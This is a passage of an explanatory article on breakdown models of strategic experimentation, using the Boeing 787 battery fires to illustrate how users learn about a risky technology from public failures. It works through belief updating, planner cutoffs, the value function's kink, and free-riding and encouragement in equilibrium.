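# Breakdown Models of Strategic Experimentation and Learning from Failures

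## What does it mean to learn about a technology from its failures?

A breakdown model of strategic experimentation describes several users of the same technology who do not know how reliable it is and find out by using it and watching for failures. The experimentation is strategic because each user also sees the others' failures, and so can learn from risks that others take. Economists analyse such situations with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. *Breakdowns* (Keller and Rady, 2015), the central treatment, introduces the problem with a case from aviation.

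### The 787 batteries

Lithium-ion batteries store more energy for their weight than the nickel-cadmium batteries that aircraft makers had usually used. Boeing put them in its 787 Dreamliner, and Airbus planned to put them in its A350. On January 7, 2013, a mechanic in Boston found heavy smoke and two flames at a battery of a Japan Airlines 787 parked at its gate with no passengers or crew aboard. Nine days later, a battery on an All Nippon Airways 787 failed in flight, and the plane made an emergency landing at Takamatsu, Japan. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then grounded the American 787 fleet.

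Before the incidents, Boeing had estimated that a battery cell would overheat and vent about once in 10 million flight hours, according to *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014), the US National Transportation Safety Board's report on the Boston incident. Cells vented in both January incidents, and the whole fleet had by then flown fewer than 52,000 hours. If Boeing's estimate had been right, the chance of two or more ventings in so few hours would have been about 1 in 74,000. Anyone who followed the news could infer that the true rate was probably much higher.

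Within a month, Airbus announced that the A350 would enter service with nickel-cadmium batteries because, it said, the causes of the two incidents remained unexplained. CAPA's *Airbus activates "Plan B" for the A350 XWB batteries* (2013) reproduces the statement, dated February 15. No A350 had yet carried a paying passenger, so the bad news Airbus acted on came entirely from another manufacturer's aircraft.

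The fires did not prove that lithium-ion batteries were unfit for airliners. Boeing kept them, enclosed each battery in stainless steel and added a duct to carry smoke out of the aircraft. FlightGlobal reported that the new installation protected the aircraft when another cell vented in January 2014. Airbus also went back to lithium-ion, and the first A350-900 with such batteries entered revenue service in January 2016. The NTSB's *Boeing 787 Battery Fire* gives an internal short circuit in one cell as the probable cause of the Boston fire, but Japanese investigators reached no firm conclusion about the second incident, according to AIN's *Japan Fails To Isolate Cause of 787 Battery Meltdown* (2014).

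### The model

Keller and Rady strip this kind of situation down to a choice between two options. The safe option has a cost that everybody knows, like the nickel-cadmium battery. The risky option is the new technology, and it is either good or bad. A bad one breaks down often enough to cost more than the safe option on average, and a good one costs less. Nobody knows at the start which it is, and its quality never changes. (The literature calls the options "arms" and the whole problem a "two-armed bandit", after the slot machine.)

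Each of N users has one unit of activity per unit of time to divide between the safe and risky options, as an airline might divide its flights between two types of aircraft. Breakdowns of the risky option arrive at random at a constant average rate, which is λ₀ if the option is good and a higher rate, λ₁, if it is bad. A user who gives a fraction k of their activity to the risky option faces breakdowns at k times that rate. Each breakdown costs the user who suffers it h on average, and a unit of time with the safe option costs s. For the better choice to depend on whether the risky option is good or bad, s must lie between λ₀h and λ₁h, the average costs per unit of time of a good and a bad risky option.

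Each user wants to minimise their own expected cost, discounted at a rate r that measures their impatience. If both good and bad options can break down, a breakdown is inconclusive evidence. If λ₀ is zero, good options never fail, so a single breakdown proves that the option is bad. The running example uses this simpler case, with the parameter values Keller and Rady chose for their two-user illustrations.

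| Symbol | Meaning | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| s | cost of the safe option per unit of time | 2 |
| h | average loss per breakdown | 8 |
| λ₁ | breakdown rate if the risky option is bad | 1 |
| λ₀ | breakdown rate if the risky option is good | 0 |
| r | discount rate | 1 |

A bad risky option therefore costs 8 per unit of time on average, a good one costs nothing, and the safe option costs 2. With a discount rate of 1, a cost one unit of time from now counts about 37% as much as the same cost today.

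The model makes four further assumptions, most of which fit the battery case imperfectly. First, the risky option has the same quality for everyone, so one user's failure is evidence about every other user's equipment. Airbus did not quite accept this, and insisted that its own battery design, developed with the supplier Saft, was robust and safe. Second, given that common quality, breakdowns occur independently across users. Third, all users see who is using the risky option and every breakdown, so they have the same information and hold the same belief. Fourth, one user's breakdown does not directly harm anyone else. The 787 grounding violated this assumption, because American operators lost the use of their aircraft after incidents on two Japanese airlines.

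The ban on direct harm is deliberate because it ensures that other users' choices affect a user's costs only by changing what that user believes, so any strategic behaviour in the model must come from learning. Fixing the technology's quality is a bigger simplification. Boeing's engineers responded to the breakdowns by altering the technology, whereas a user in the model can only keep using the risky option or stop.

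### How the belief moves

Let p be the users' shared estimate of the probability that the risky option is bad. They revise p as evidence comes in, using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability.

Suppose that p is 0.40 and that one user gives all their activity to the risky option for one unit of time. Picture 1,000 such situations. In 600 of them the option is good and never fails. In the other 400 it is bad and breaks down at rate 1, so a share e⁻¹ of these, about 37% or 147 options, have not failed by the end of the period. A user who has seen no breakdown must be in one of the remaining 747 situations, so the probability that the option is bad has dropped to 147/747, or about 0.20.

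If two users take the risk at once, only a share e⁻², or about 14%, of bad options have no breakdown with either user during the period. About 54 bad options then remain among 654 failure-free cases, so p falls to about 0.08.

The general rule follows the same steps. Write K for the total use of the risky option, the sum of all users' fractions k. If K stays constant and no breakdown occurs for a time t, the belief becomes

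p(t) = p·e^(−Kλ₁t) / (1 − p + p·e^(−Kλ₁t)).

The numerator is the probability that the option is bad and has not failed. The denominator adds the probability that it is good. The odds p/(1 − p) follow a simpler rule, shrinking by the factor e^(−Kλ₁t). The belief p falls at the rate Kλ₁p(1 − p), which is proportional to K and greatest when the users are most uncertain, at p = 0.5.

| Failure-free time | p with one user | p with two users |
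|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

Two users reach a given belief in half the time one user needs, because the belief depends only on the total amount of failure-free use across users.

A breakdown has a quite different effect. With λ₀ at zero, Bayes' rule sends p straight to 1, whatever its value a moment before and however many people were using the option. Everyone then moves to the safe option for good. (If good options also failed now and then, a breakdown would raise p but stop short of 1.)

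The slow fall and the sudden jump in the belief cancel out on average. Starting from 0.40 with one user, the belief ends the period near 0.20 with probability about 0.75 and at 1 with probability about 0.25, which averages to 0.40. Users therefore cannot expect in advance to become more optimistic, although they will usually be a little reassured and occasionally get very bad news.

### The myopic cutoff

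How pessimistic can users be and still choose the risky option? The easiest answer is that of a myopic user, who compares today's expected costs and gives no weight to learning. With a belief of p, the risky option breaks down at an expected rate of pλ₁ and costs pλ₁h per unit of time. It is the cheaper choice as long as this is less than s. The two costs are equal at the myopic cutoff,

pₘ = s/(λ₁h) = 2/(1 × 8) = 0.25.

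For positive λ₀, the formula becomes (s − λ₀h)/((λ₁ − λ₀)h). At p = 0.40, the expected cost per unit of time is 3.2 for the risky option and 2 for the safe one, so a myopic user stays with the safe option.

The safe option produces no information about the risky one. If all users are myopic and start with a belief of 0.40 that the risky option is bad, their belief never changes and they pay 2 per unit of time forever, even though there is a 60% chance that the risky option would have cost them nothing. Someone who could learn immediately and for free whether the risky option is bad would expect to pay only 0.8 per unit of time, because they would pay 2 in the 40% of cases where it is bad and nothing otherwise.

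The gap between 2 and 0.8 is the reason to experiment, which in this literature means using the risky option while its quality is uncertain. A user who looks ahead will accept some extra cost today to learn from a failure or from a period without one, and so has a cutoff above 0.25. A planner, an imagined decision-maker who minimises the users' average cost, would have an even higher cutoff, because the planner counts the benefit of the information to every user.

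### Why silence is good news here

In the breakdown model, users become more confident when a period passes without news, whereas they become more doubtful in models where news comes as breakthroughs, or successes. Keller, Rady and Cripps (2004), in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*, give the example of health authorities trying out a new drug that is either highly effective or little better than a placebo. A cure reveals that the drug works, but all the authorities become more doubtful as patients go on taking it without being cured. Similarly, each month that oil companies explore a new site without finding oil makes it more likely that the site is barren.

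The running example shows the reversal. Let the probability that the option is bad again start at p = 0.40, but suppose that a good option produces breakthroughs at rate 1 and a bad one produces nothing. If one user sees no breakthrough in one unit of time, the probability that the option is bad rises to about 0.64. If two users see none, it rises to about 0.83. In both models, users ask which kind of option would more probably have produced no news. The absence of news is therefore evidence for the technology when only bad options produce news, and evidence against it when only good ones do. *Balanced Social Learning* (2026) uses the same contrast in a model of how people learn from one another's choices. Each use without bad news raises the log-odds that the option is valuable by a fixed amount, while a technology known only by its breakthroughs seems less likely to be valuable until one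 arrives.

Whether users learn from breakthroughs or breakdowns affects how experimentation ends and which mistakes they make. With breakthroughs, users grow more pessimistic while no news arrives and give up once their beliefs reach a cutoff, so they may abandon a good technology that was merely slow to succeed. With conclusive breakdowns, they grow more optimistic while no news arrives. Once all of them have begun using the risky option, they continue until something fails, so they never abandon a good technology, though they may mistakenly never start using it. *Learning, Experimentation and Information Design*, a survey by Hörner and Skrzypacz (2016), attributes the two models' different predictions to this difference in how beliefs drift.

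### What users do to one another

Because breakdowns are public, information is a public good: one user bears the cost of experimenting, and all the others learn for free. Users are therefore tempted to free-ride, using the risky option less because others' use of it will reveal its quality. In the running example, a user at p = 0.40 pays 1.2 per unit of time above the safe cost to experiment. If a second user is already experimenting, the first can stay with the safe option and watch. After about 0.69 units of time without a breakdown, the belief will fall to 0.25, where the risky option no longer costs extra. If a breakdown occurs before then, the user who watched has lost nothing.

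The encouragement effect works in the opposite direction. It leads a user to take the risk at beliefs where a lone user would not, because favourable evidence will bring the others in. Keller and Rady (2010), in *Strategic experimentation with Poisson bandits*, give two conditions for this effect: the first user's experimentation must make others more likely to use the risky option later, and their later use must benefit the first user. Under breakdowns, the favourable evidence is a period without failures. It lowers p for everybody, and those who then join in produce more information, from which the first user also learns.

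To predict how users respond to these forces, game theorists look for a Markov perfect equilibrium. This is a set of strategies, one for each user, in which every user's choice depends only on the current shared belief, and no user could lower their own expected cost by changing strategy, whatever that belief is. Because choices depend only on the current belief, the equilibrium excludes arrangements in which users track who has taken a fair share of the risk and punish those who have not. Hörner and Skrzypacz report that this exclusion accounts for much of the inefficiency in the models' equilibria.

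### Where the model comes from

Most of these ideas go back to *Strategic Experimentation* (Bolton and Harris, 1999), which extended the bandit problem from one decision-maker to many and analysed free-riding and encouragement among them. In that model the returns of the risky option fluctuate continuously, so good and bad news arrive in a steady stream of tiny amounts. Keller and colleagues (2005) replaced this with rare, conclusive breakthroughs, which made the mathematics far easier. In 2010 Keller and Rady let bad options succeed occasionally too, and in 2015 they replaced successes with costly failures and found that the results were not simply the earlier ones in reverse. Hörner and Skrzypacz describe such models as abstract, with few direct economic applications, though the ideas have spread widely through the theory of learning and incentives. Renault, Solan and Vieille (2025) call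 the 2005 version the "workhorse" of the field. Their paper, *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs*, keeps users' choices public but hides the outcomes. In its breakthrough model, hiding outcomes never reduces the amount of experimentation, since others may think a user who persists with the risky option has already succeeded.

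## How much risk should one user, or a group acting as one, accept?

A user who looks ahead will take the risk at some beliefs above the myopic cutoff of 0.25, and a group acting as one will take it at even higher beliefs. When breakdowns are conclusive, a short calculation gives the exact cutoffs. The calculation is for a planner who chooses for the group, and a lone user counts as a group of one. Only the bad option's failure rate matters in this case, so λ without a subscript denotes that rate.

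### The planner's only real decision

The planner should either use the risky option from the start until it breaks down or never use it. A breakdown proves that the option is bad, so everyone should then stop for good. As long as no breakdown occurs, p falls, so a planner who thought the risk worth taking earlier has even more reason to take it now and should not stop. Delaying the start doesn't help, because the safe option produces no information and the planner would face the same choice later.

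The planner gains nothing by letting only some of the users take the risk, because each extra unit of use brings the same expected extra cost and the same amount of information. If it is worth having one user try the option, it is worth having all of them try it. The planner therefore decides once, at the start, whether everyone uses the risky option until its first failure or nobody ever uses it.

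Keller and Rady compare the two plans by expressing every cost as a steady payment. Never using the risky option costs s per unit of time. A payment of x per unit of time, continued forever, has a discounted total of x/r, so a single breakdown with a loss of h is equivalent to paying rh per unit of time from then on. In the running example r is 1, so one loss of 8 is equivalent to paying 8 per unit of time forever.

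The expected cost of trying the option follows in four steps.

1. With probability 1 − p the option is good. It never fails, and the users pay nothing.
2. With probability p the option is bad. Each user has breakdowns at rate λ, so the group's first one arrives at rate Nλ, at some random time τ.
3. From time τ on, each user pays s for the safe option. One of them has also lost h, which averages h/N per user and is equivalent to a steady payment of rh/N. Seen from the start, the cost per user is e^(−rτ)(rh/N + s).
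4. The average value of the discount factor e^(−rτ) is Nλ/(r + Nλ). This fraction is larger when breakdowns come quickly and smaller when users are impatient.

Multiplying these together gives the expected cost per user:

p × Nλ/(r + Nλ) × (rh/N + s).

For one user in the running example, the discount factor averages 1/2 and the payments after a breakdown are worth 8 + 2 = 10, so trying the option costs 5p. For two users, the factor is 2/3 and the payments are worth 4 + 2 = 6, which makes 4p each. The planner should start if this cost is below s, and the two are equal at the cutoff,

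(r + Nλ)s / ((rh + Ns)λ).

With the running example's numbers, this simplifies to (1 + N)/(4 + N). A lone user should try the risky option at any belief up to 0.40, and a pair acting together should do so up to 0.50. At a belief of 0.45, the expected cost of trying it is 2.25 for a lone user, which is more than the safe cost of 2, but only 1.80 for each member of a pair.

### Why a larger group accepts more risk

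| Users | Cutoff | Cost per user at p = 0.40 | Average time to first breakdown, if bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.60 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 1.20 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 0.79 | 1.02 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.01 |

A group finds out sooner than a lone user whether the option is bad, and its N members can split the cost of the single breakdown that reveals it. As N grows, the cost per user at p = 0.40 approaches 0.8, the expected cost for a user who could learn the truth immediately and for free, and the cutoff approaches 1. A large enough group should try an option that is almost certainly bad, because each member loses very little if it is bad and gains for as long as they use it if it is good.

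Dividing the top and bottom of the cutoff formula by N shows that the cutoff depends on r and N only through the ratio r/N, so a group of ten has the same cutoff as one user who is ten times as patient. If a breakdown caused a loss of 80 instead of 8, the myopic cutoff would be 0.025 and a lone user's would be 0.05, but a group of 100 would still have a cutoff of 0.72.

That last figure is a reason for caution, because the planner minimises an average and ignores that one user bears the whole loss. A planner who gave extra weight to that user's loss would accept less risk.

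The result also depends on everyone stopping immediately after the first failure. If a very large group instead needs a tenth of a unit of time to stop, and the option is bad, each member keeps paying 8 per unit of time during the delay, regardless of the group's size. Their expected cost in the bad case is then about 2.57 instead of 2, and the cutoff for a group that starts all at once can no longer rise above 0.78. With this delay, a large group would do better to let a few members go first, a precaution that has no value in the basic model.

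### What the ability to stop is worth

Keller and Rady rewrite the cost of trying the option as the difference between two terms:

λhp − Nλ/(r + Nλ) × (λh − s)p.

The first term, 8p in the running example, is the expected cost of committing to the risky option forever. The second is the value of being able to switch to the safe option after a breakdown. For a lone user it is p × 1/2 × 6 = 3p, where p is the probability that the option is bad, 1/2 is the average discount factor for the wait until the first breakdown, and 6 is what the user saves per unit of time by switching.

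At p = 0.40, a lone user who had to commit to the risky option would face an expected cost of 3.2. Being able to stop lowers this by 1.2 to 2, the same as the safe cost. It lowers the cost for each member of a pair by 1.6, because they expect to stop sooner.

A user who had to commit would start only if 8p were less than 2, so their cutoff would be 0.25. This is the myopic cutoff, even if the user is far-sighted. They learn from every breakdown but cannot act on what they learn, so the information has no value. The whole gap between 0.25 and 0.40 therefore comes from being able to stop.

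The gap shrinks when changing back is expensive. If a lone user must pay a one-off cost of 2 to change back, perhaps to break a contract or replace equipment, the cost of trying the option rises from 5p to 6p and the cutoff falls to 0.33. If changing back costs 6, the user gains nothing by doing it, and the cutoff is 0.25 again. The risk worth taking therefore depends on how easily users can change back as well as on how dangerous the technology may be.

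### Why the cost curve has a kink

The value function gives the lowest expected cost a user can achieve at each belief p. For a lone user in the running example, it is the straight line 5p up to a belief of 0.40 and then stays flat at 2, so its slope drops from 5 to 0 at the cutoff. For a pair, the slope drops from 4 to 0 at a belief of 0.50.

A kink of this kind is unusual. In most problems about when to stop, the two parts of the value function have the same value and the same slope where they join, at the edge of the stopping region (the set of beliefs at which stopping is best). This rule is called "smooth pasting" or "smooth fit". Keller and Rady trace its first formulation to a 1958 paper by Vladimir Mikhalevich on statistical testing, and economists have used it widely since Paul Samuelson's 1965 work on pricing warrants, which are a kind of stock option. It is popular because it supplies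 an extra equation for finding the cutoff.

It fails here because a lone user gains different amounts from a brief trial on either side of the cutoff. At a belief of 0.41, a trial costs 1.28 per unit of time more than the safe option. If the option breaks down, the user knows that it is bad and stays with the safe one. If it doesn't, the belief falls very slightly below 0.41, where the user still prefers the safe option. Neither result changes what the user does next, so the information is worth nothing.

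When p is just below 0.40, a breakdown still sends the user to the safe option, but a moment without one now makes the user slightly more confident in the risky option, which they will keep using. Without a breakdown, p falls at the rate λp(1 − p), which is 0.24 at the cutoff, and each unit of decline in p saves 5. The trial therefore gains 0.24 × 5 = 1.2 per unit of time, which equals the extra cost of the risky option at that belief.

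The gain from trying jumps from 0 to 1.2 as the belief crosses the cutoff. Just inside the cutoff, this gain comes entirely from the slope of the value function, so the slope must jump too.

For a user at 0.41, persisting until a run without breakdowns lowers the belief below 0.40 costs 5 × 0.41 = 2.05 on average, slightly more than staying safe. Short trials are worthless at that belief.

### Why breakthroughs give a smooth curve

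The breakthrough model of Keller and colleagues has no such kink. For comparison, suppose the same numbers are gains: the safe option pays 2 per unit of time, a good risky option produces successes worth 8 each at rate 1, and a bad one produces nothing. Under their formula, a lone user should give up on the risky option when the probability that it is good falls to 1/7, which means a belief p of about 0.86 that it is bad.

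At that point, a trial gives up 2 − 8/7 = 6/7 of income per unit of time, or about 0.86. The expected gain is also 6/7, because there is a one-in-seven chance that the option is good, in which case it reveals itself at rate 1 and raises the user's income by 6. Unlike the gain from silence in the breakdown model, this gain is also present on the stopping side of the cutoff, because a breakthrough would change the user's mind there too. It grows gradually as the option looks better, and at the cutoff it covers the lost income by itself. No gain from the slope is needed, so the curve's slope at the cutoff is zero on both sides and the curve is smooth there.

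With breakthroughs, users become more pessimistic as time passes without one, and they stop when their belief that the option is good falls to the cutoff. Even an efficient group therefore sometimes abandons a good option. In the example just given, if the option is equally likely to be good or bad at the start, a lone user abandons one in six good options and a pair acting together abandons one in nine. With conclusive breakdowns, users become more optimistic as time passes without one, so the cutoff only determines whether they begin.

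Bad news does not always produce a kink. Keller and Rady mention a model by Jean-Paul Décamps and Thomas Mariotti in which firms watch for conclusive bad news about an investment and stop learning once they are optimistic enough to invest. When no bad news arrives, these firms grow more optimistic and move closer to stopping, and smooth pasting holds. It would also hold if costs fluctuated continuously, as returns do in Bolton and Harris's model, because the belief would then immediately fluctuate across the cutoff. Smooth pasting depends on whether a belief that starts at the edge of the stopping region immediately enters it. If it does, mathematicians call the boundary "regular".

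Alili and Kyprianou (2005), in *Some Remarks on First Passage of Lévy Processes, the American Put*, studied the best time to use an option to sell a stock whose price may jump. They proved that in these problems the curve is smooth exactly when the boundary is regular, and suggested this as a rule of thumb for other problems. De Angelis and Peskir (2018), in *Global C¹ Regularity of the Value Function in Optimal Stopping Problems*, later proved in much greater generality that, under some technical conditions, a regular boundary guarantees a smooth curve. Their theorem does not imply that an irregular boundary must produce a kink. Keller and Rady establish the kink in the breakdown model by comparing gains and costs directly.

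### The precedent in statistics

Statisticians studied the same problem before economists did. Peskir and Shiryaev (2000), in *Sequential Testing Problems for Poisson Processes*, consider an observer who watches events arrive at random and wants to know whether their average rate is high or low. The observer pays for watching and for reaching a wrong conclusion, and must decide when to stop and which rate to accept.

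The best policy uses two thresholds for the probability that the rate is high. In one example, the low rate is 1, the high rate is 5, and the observer loses 1 per unit of time spent watching and 2 for either mistake. The observer should conclude that the rate is low when the probability falls to about 0.22, conclude that it is high when the probability reaches about 0.70, and keep watching in between.

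Between events, the probability declines gradually, as p does in the breakdown model, and each event makes it jump up. It therefore reaches the lower threshold gradually but can cross the upper one only by jumping. For instance, an event that occurs when the probability is 0.50 raises it to about 0.83, and the observer stops. Peskir and Shiryaev found that the value function is smooth at the lower threshold but has a kink at the upper one, where they could require only that the two parts of the curve meet. This weaker condition is called continuous fit, or continuous pasting. In the abstract of *Solution of the Bayesian Sequential Testing Problem for a Poisson Process* (1998), an earlier version of the work, they called it an "unexpected novelty".

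The cutoff in the breakdown model corresponds to their upper threshold, and the cutoff in the breakthrough model to the lower one. The models correspond only in how the belief moves, since the observer pays to watch and is not harmed by the events themselves.

### What the kink changes in practice

The cost curve has a kink at the cutoff, so applying smooth pasting to the breakdown model gives the wrong cutoff. Smooth pasting sets the slope to zero at the cutoff, which means that a period without breakdowns brings no gain there. The extra cost of the risky option must then also be zero, and that is true only at the myopic cutoff. The rule therefore gives a cutoff of 0.25 for a lone user, a pair or a group of a hundred, and leaves out the value of learning, which the model is designed to measure. At a belief of 0.40, a pair using this cutoff would each incur a cost of 2 per unit of time, when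 trying the risky option would have cost them 1.6 on average.

The correct way to find the cutoff is to match values alone. With a cutoff of 0.45, a lone user's expected cost just below it would be 2.25, and the user could save 0.25 by staying safe. With a cutoff of 0.35, the expected cost would be 1.75 just below it and 2 just above, so the user would be turning down a worthwhile risk. The two costs are equal only at a cutoff of 0.40. One equation is enough because the cost curve is already fixed at its other end, where a user who is certain that the option is good has an expected cost of zero.

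Behaviour also changes sharply at the kink. Suppose one pair initially puts the chance that the risky option is bad at 0.49, and another puts it at 0.51. The first pair adopts the option completely, and after five units of time its members will either have seen a breakdown or put that chance below 1 in 20,000. The second pair never tries the option, so its belief stays at 0.51. Yet the two pairs' expected costs at the start were almost the same, 1.96 and 2 per user.

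In the breakthrough example, a small difference in belief changes what users do only slightly. A lone user who begins at 0.85, just on the optimistic side of the cutoff, tries the option for about 0.06 units of time and gives up if nothing has happened, while one who begins at 0.87 does not try it. But with breakdowns, two sensible planners who disagree only slightly about the risk can make opposite choices, and the one who stays safe will never see evidence that could settle the disagreement.

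## How do free-riding and encouragement work when only failures bring news?

A pair acting together should try the risky option at any belief up to 0.50. Two users who each care only about their own costs use it fully at beliefs up to 0.33, partly between 0.33 and about 0.456, and not at all above that. They use it less than the pair acting together because of free-riding. Because of encouragement, they still use it at some beliefs above 0.40, where a lone user would refuse.

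### Is it worth taking the risk yourself?

In the running example, a unit of risky use costs 8p − 2 more than a unit of safe use, where p is the probability that the option is bad. Risky use also produces information, which is worth the same to a user no matter who produces it. A user should take the risk if the information is worth more than the extra cost.

Keller and Rady turn this into a test that needs only the user's own expected cost. A user who stays with the safe option pays s and receives the learning gain from every unit of the others' use. If the user is indifferent between the two options, the learning gain per unit equals the extra cost, so the user's expected cost is

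s − (others' total use) × (λhp − s).

If the expected cost is below this figure, the learning gain exceeds the extra cost and the user should choose the risky option. If it is above the figure, the safe option is better. If the two are equal, any division between the options is equally good.

Suppose two users both use the risky option fully, which costs each 4p. At a belief of 0.30, the figure in the test is 2 − 0.4 = 1.6 and each user's cost is 1.2, so both are right to continue. At 0.40, the figure is 2 − 1.2 = 0.8 and each user's cost is 1.6, so either would do better to switch to the safe option and watch.

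At a belief of 0.40, while one user tries the option, the belief falls at a rate of 0.24 as long as no breakdown occurs. Each unit of decline saves 4, a gain of 0.96. A breakdown, which arrives at an expected rate of 0.4, raises the cost from 1.6 to 2, an expected loss of 0.16. Each user therefore has a net gain of 0.8, while trying the option adds a cost of 1.2. A planner counts the gain to both users, 1.6, and has the user try the option, but a user who counts only their own 0.8 does not try it.

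### Replying to someone who ignores you

Hörner and Skrzypacz explain the two effects by asking how a user should respond if the others behave as they would alone. In the running example, suppose the other user takes the risk at beliefs up to 0.40 and never above. The best reply has four parts:

- Up to 0.33, use the risky option too.
- Between 0.33 and 0.40, stay safe and let the other user find out.
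- Between 0.40 and about 0.46, take the risk alone.
- Above 0.46, stay safe.

The user takes the risk at 0.45 because nobody else will produce the information there. At 0.38 the option seems safer, but the user avoids it because the other user is already producing the information. Starting at 0.45, the user needs about 0.2 units of time without a breakdown to bring the belief down to 0.40. The other user then takes over, and the first can stay safe until the belief reaches 0.33. This plan has an expected cost of 1.91, compared with 2 for staying safe throughout and 2.25 for a lone user who tries the option.

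These two plans are not an equilibrium, because just above 0.46, where the replying user stops, the other user could gain by taking the risk and drawing the replying user back in. Some equilibria give the users different roles, but the simplest to solve is the one in which everyone follows the same strategy.

### The equilibrium when everyone behaves alike

Keller and Rady prove that the game has exactly one symmetric Markov perfect equilibrium. They find it by starting with the most optimistic beliefs and working upwards.

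**Full use.** Everyone uses the risky option fully as long as each user would still want to when all the others do. For two users, this requires 4p to be no greater than 2 − (8p − 2), so the limit is p = 1/3. For N users, the limit is

(r + Nλ)s / ((rh + s + (N − 1)λh)λ),

which simplifies to (1 + N)/(1 + 4N) in the running example.

**Partial use.** Above this limit, a user would rather watch if the others used the option fully, but would rather take the risk if nobody else did. In equilibrium, each user therefore gives the risky option just enough of their activity to leave the others indifferent. An airline might, for instance, fly the new aircraft on 29% of its routes. Let W(p) be a user's expected cost in this region. Indifference means that the learning gain equals the extra cost:

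p(1 − p)W′(p) − p(2 − W(p)) = 8p − 2.

The first term is what a user saves as silence lowers the belief, and the second is what a user loses when a breakdown sends everyone to the safe option. For two users, the solution that joins the full-use region at p = 1/3 is

W(p) = 8 − (1 − p)[10 + 2 ln 2 + 2 ln(p/(1 − p))].

Each user's share of risky use follows from the test above. It is (s − W(p)) divided by (N − 1)(λhp − s).

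The expected cost W(p) rises with p and reaches the safe cost of 2 at p ≈ 0.456. Above this starting threshold, everyone stays with the safe option.

| Belief p | Extra cost per unit of risky use | Each user's share of risky use | Expected cost per user | Cost under a planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.40 | 100% | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 0.35 | 0.80 | 75% | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| 0.40 | 1.20 | 29% | 1.65 | 1.60 |
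| 0.45 | 1.60 | 3% | 1.96 | 1.80 |
| 0.48 | 1.84 | 0% | 2.00 | 1.92 |

At beliefs between about 0.37 and 0.40, two users' combined use is less than one unit, so they learn more slowly than a lone user would. They are still better off than a lone user because each does only part of the experimenting.

Use accelerates as long as nothing fails. A pair that starts with a belief of 0.45 begins with a share of about 3% each. As time passes without a breakdown, the belief falls and both users increase their shares, reaching full use after about 1.3 units of time. Under a planner, the belief would fall by the same amount in a quarter of a unit.

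At a belief of 0.48, neither user tries the option, so the belief stays there forever. Trying it together would lower each user's cost from 2 to 1.92, but neither will go first, because a first user would bear the whole extra cost of 1.84 per unit of use and gain less than that from learning.

### What changes as more users join

| Users | Full use up to | Some use up to | Planner's cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
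| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.51 | 0.97 |

Free-riding gets worse with more users. If 99 others are already trying the risky option, the information will arrive almost immediately, so a user has almost no reason to accept a lower expected payoff now to speed it up. The full-use limit therefore falls towards the myopic cutoff of 0.25, where the risky and safe options have the same expected immediate payoff.

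The same problem limits total use. At a belief of 0.40, two users together give the risky option 0.58 units of activity, ten users give it 0.66 and a hundred give it 0.69. A hundred users therefore learn more slowly than one person using the risky option full time, while a planner would have all hundred use it. Each user still benefits from having more users, since the expected cost at 0.40 falls from 1.65 with two users to 1.28 with ten and 1.18 with a hundred. Under the planner's policy, the costs are 1.60, 1.02 and 0.82.

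Encouragement also grows with the number of users, but it soon levels off. The starting threshold never rises above about 0.512, however many users there are. At most, a large crowd gives a user who helps lower the belief almost immediate knowledge once the belief gets close to 0.25. That benefit is limited, and each user still bears the full extra cost of their own use. A planner spreads that cost over everyone, so the planner's cutoff approaches 1 as the number of users grows.

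A large group loses most when the belief lies between the two thresholds. At a belief of 0.60, a planner for a hundred users would reduce the expected cost to 1.24 each. Without a planner, all hundred stay with the safe option, at a cost of 2 each.

### Why encouragement survives when one failure is proof

Bolton and Harris describe encouragement as a user experimenting more today so that others' experiments start to produce information sooner.

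Encouragement can work even when a single breakdown is conclusive. A breakdown would leave nothing to learn from the others, but they join after a period without one. If that period has lowered the probability that the option is bad from 0.45 to 0.40, the user who started can still learn from the others' use.

Keller and Rady prove that the starting threshold is always above the lone user's cutoff. It cannot be lower, because a user in the game could ignore the others and so can't do worse than a lone user. Suppose it were exactly 0.40. For users to be indifferent there, the cost curve would have to reach that point with a slope of 1.2/0.24 = 5, the same as the lone user's line, 5p. But the equilibrium curve bends upwards, so just below 0.40 it would lie above that line, and users would be worse off than if they were alone. The threshold must therefore be higher. Keller and Rady suggest that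 the chance to learn from one another would lead aircraft makers to experiment with a new battery sooner.

### How breakthroughs differ

The result is different when news arrives as successes. In the breakthrough version of the running example, a lone user gives up once the probability that the option is bad rises to about 0.86. Keller and colleagues found that in the symmetric equilibrium everyone gives up at this same probability, however many users there are. A planner for two users would continue until the probability reached 0.90.

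In this model, a user who keeps using the option past the cutoff where a lone user would stop can bring the others back only by having a success. A success proves that the option is good, so the others' later use tells the successful user nothing new. Without a success, everyone becomes more pessimistic about the option and the others stay away. A user at the cutoff therefore makes the same choice as a lone user.

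Users still free-ride, which makes their use of the risky option dwindle. With two users, both use it fully until the probability that it is bad reaches about 0.78. Each gives it 38% of their activity when that probability is 0.80 and only 2% at 0.84. Their use falls so quickly that the belief does not reach the cutoff in finite time. If the option is equally likely to be good or bad at the start, any number of users will together abandon one in six good options, the same proportion as a lone user.

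When users learn from breakthroughs, there is a slow final stage in which they divide their activity between the two options. Keller and colleagues show that each user's expected payoff in this stage does not depend on how many others there are. The stage ends at the lone user's cutoff, and working back from there gives the same payoffs for any number of users. Users who learn from breakdowns instead end up in the full-use region if no breakdowns occur, and a larger group learns faster there. This raises their expected payoffs even at the more pessimistic beliefs where they begin.

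Encouragement requires good news that is inconclusive, so whether news comes from successes or failures doesn't fully explain it. In their 2010 paper, Keller and Rady let bad options succeed occasionally too, and found encouragement in every Markov perfect equilibrium. A success in their model brings the other players back to experimenting without proving that the option is good, so the pioneer can still learn from them. In the breakdown model, the absence of breakdowns is always inconclusive good news.

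### Why users would refuse a small free signal

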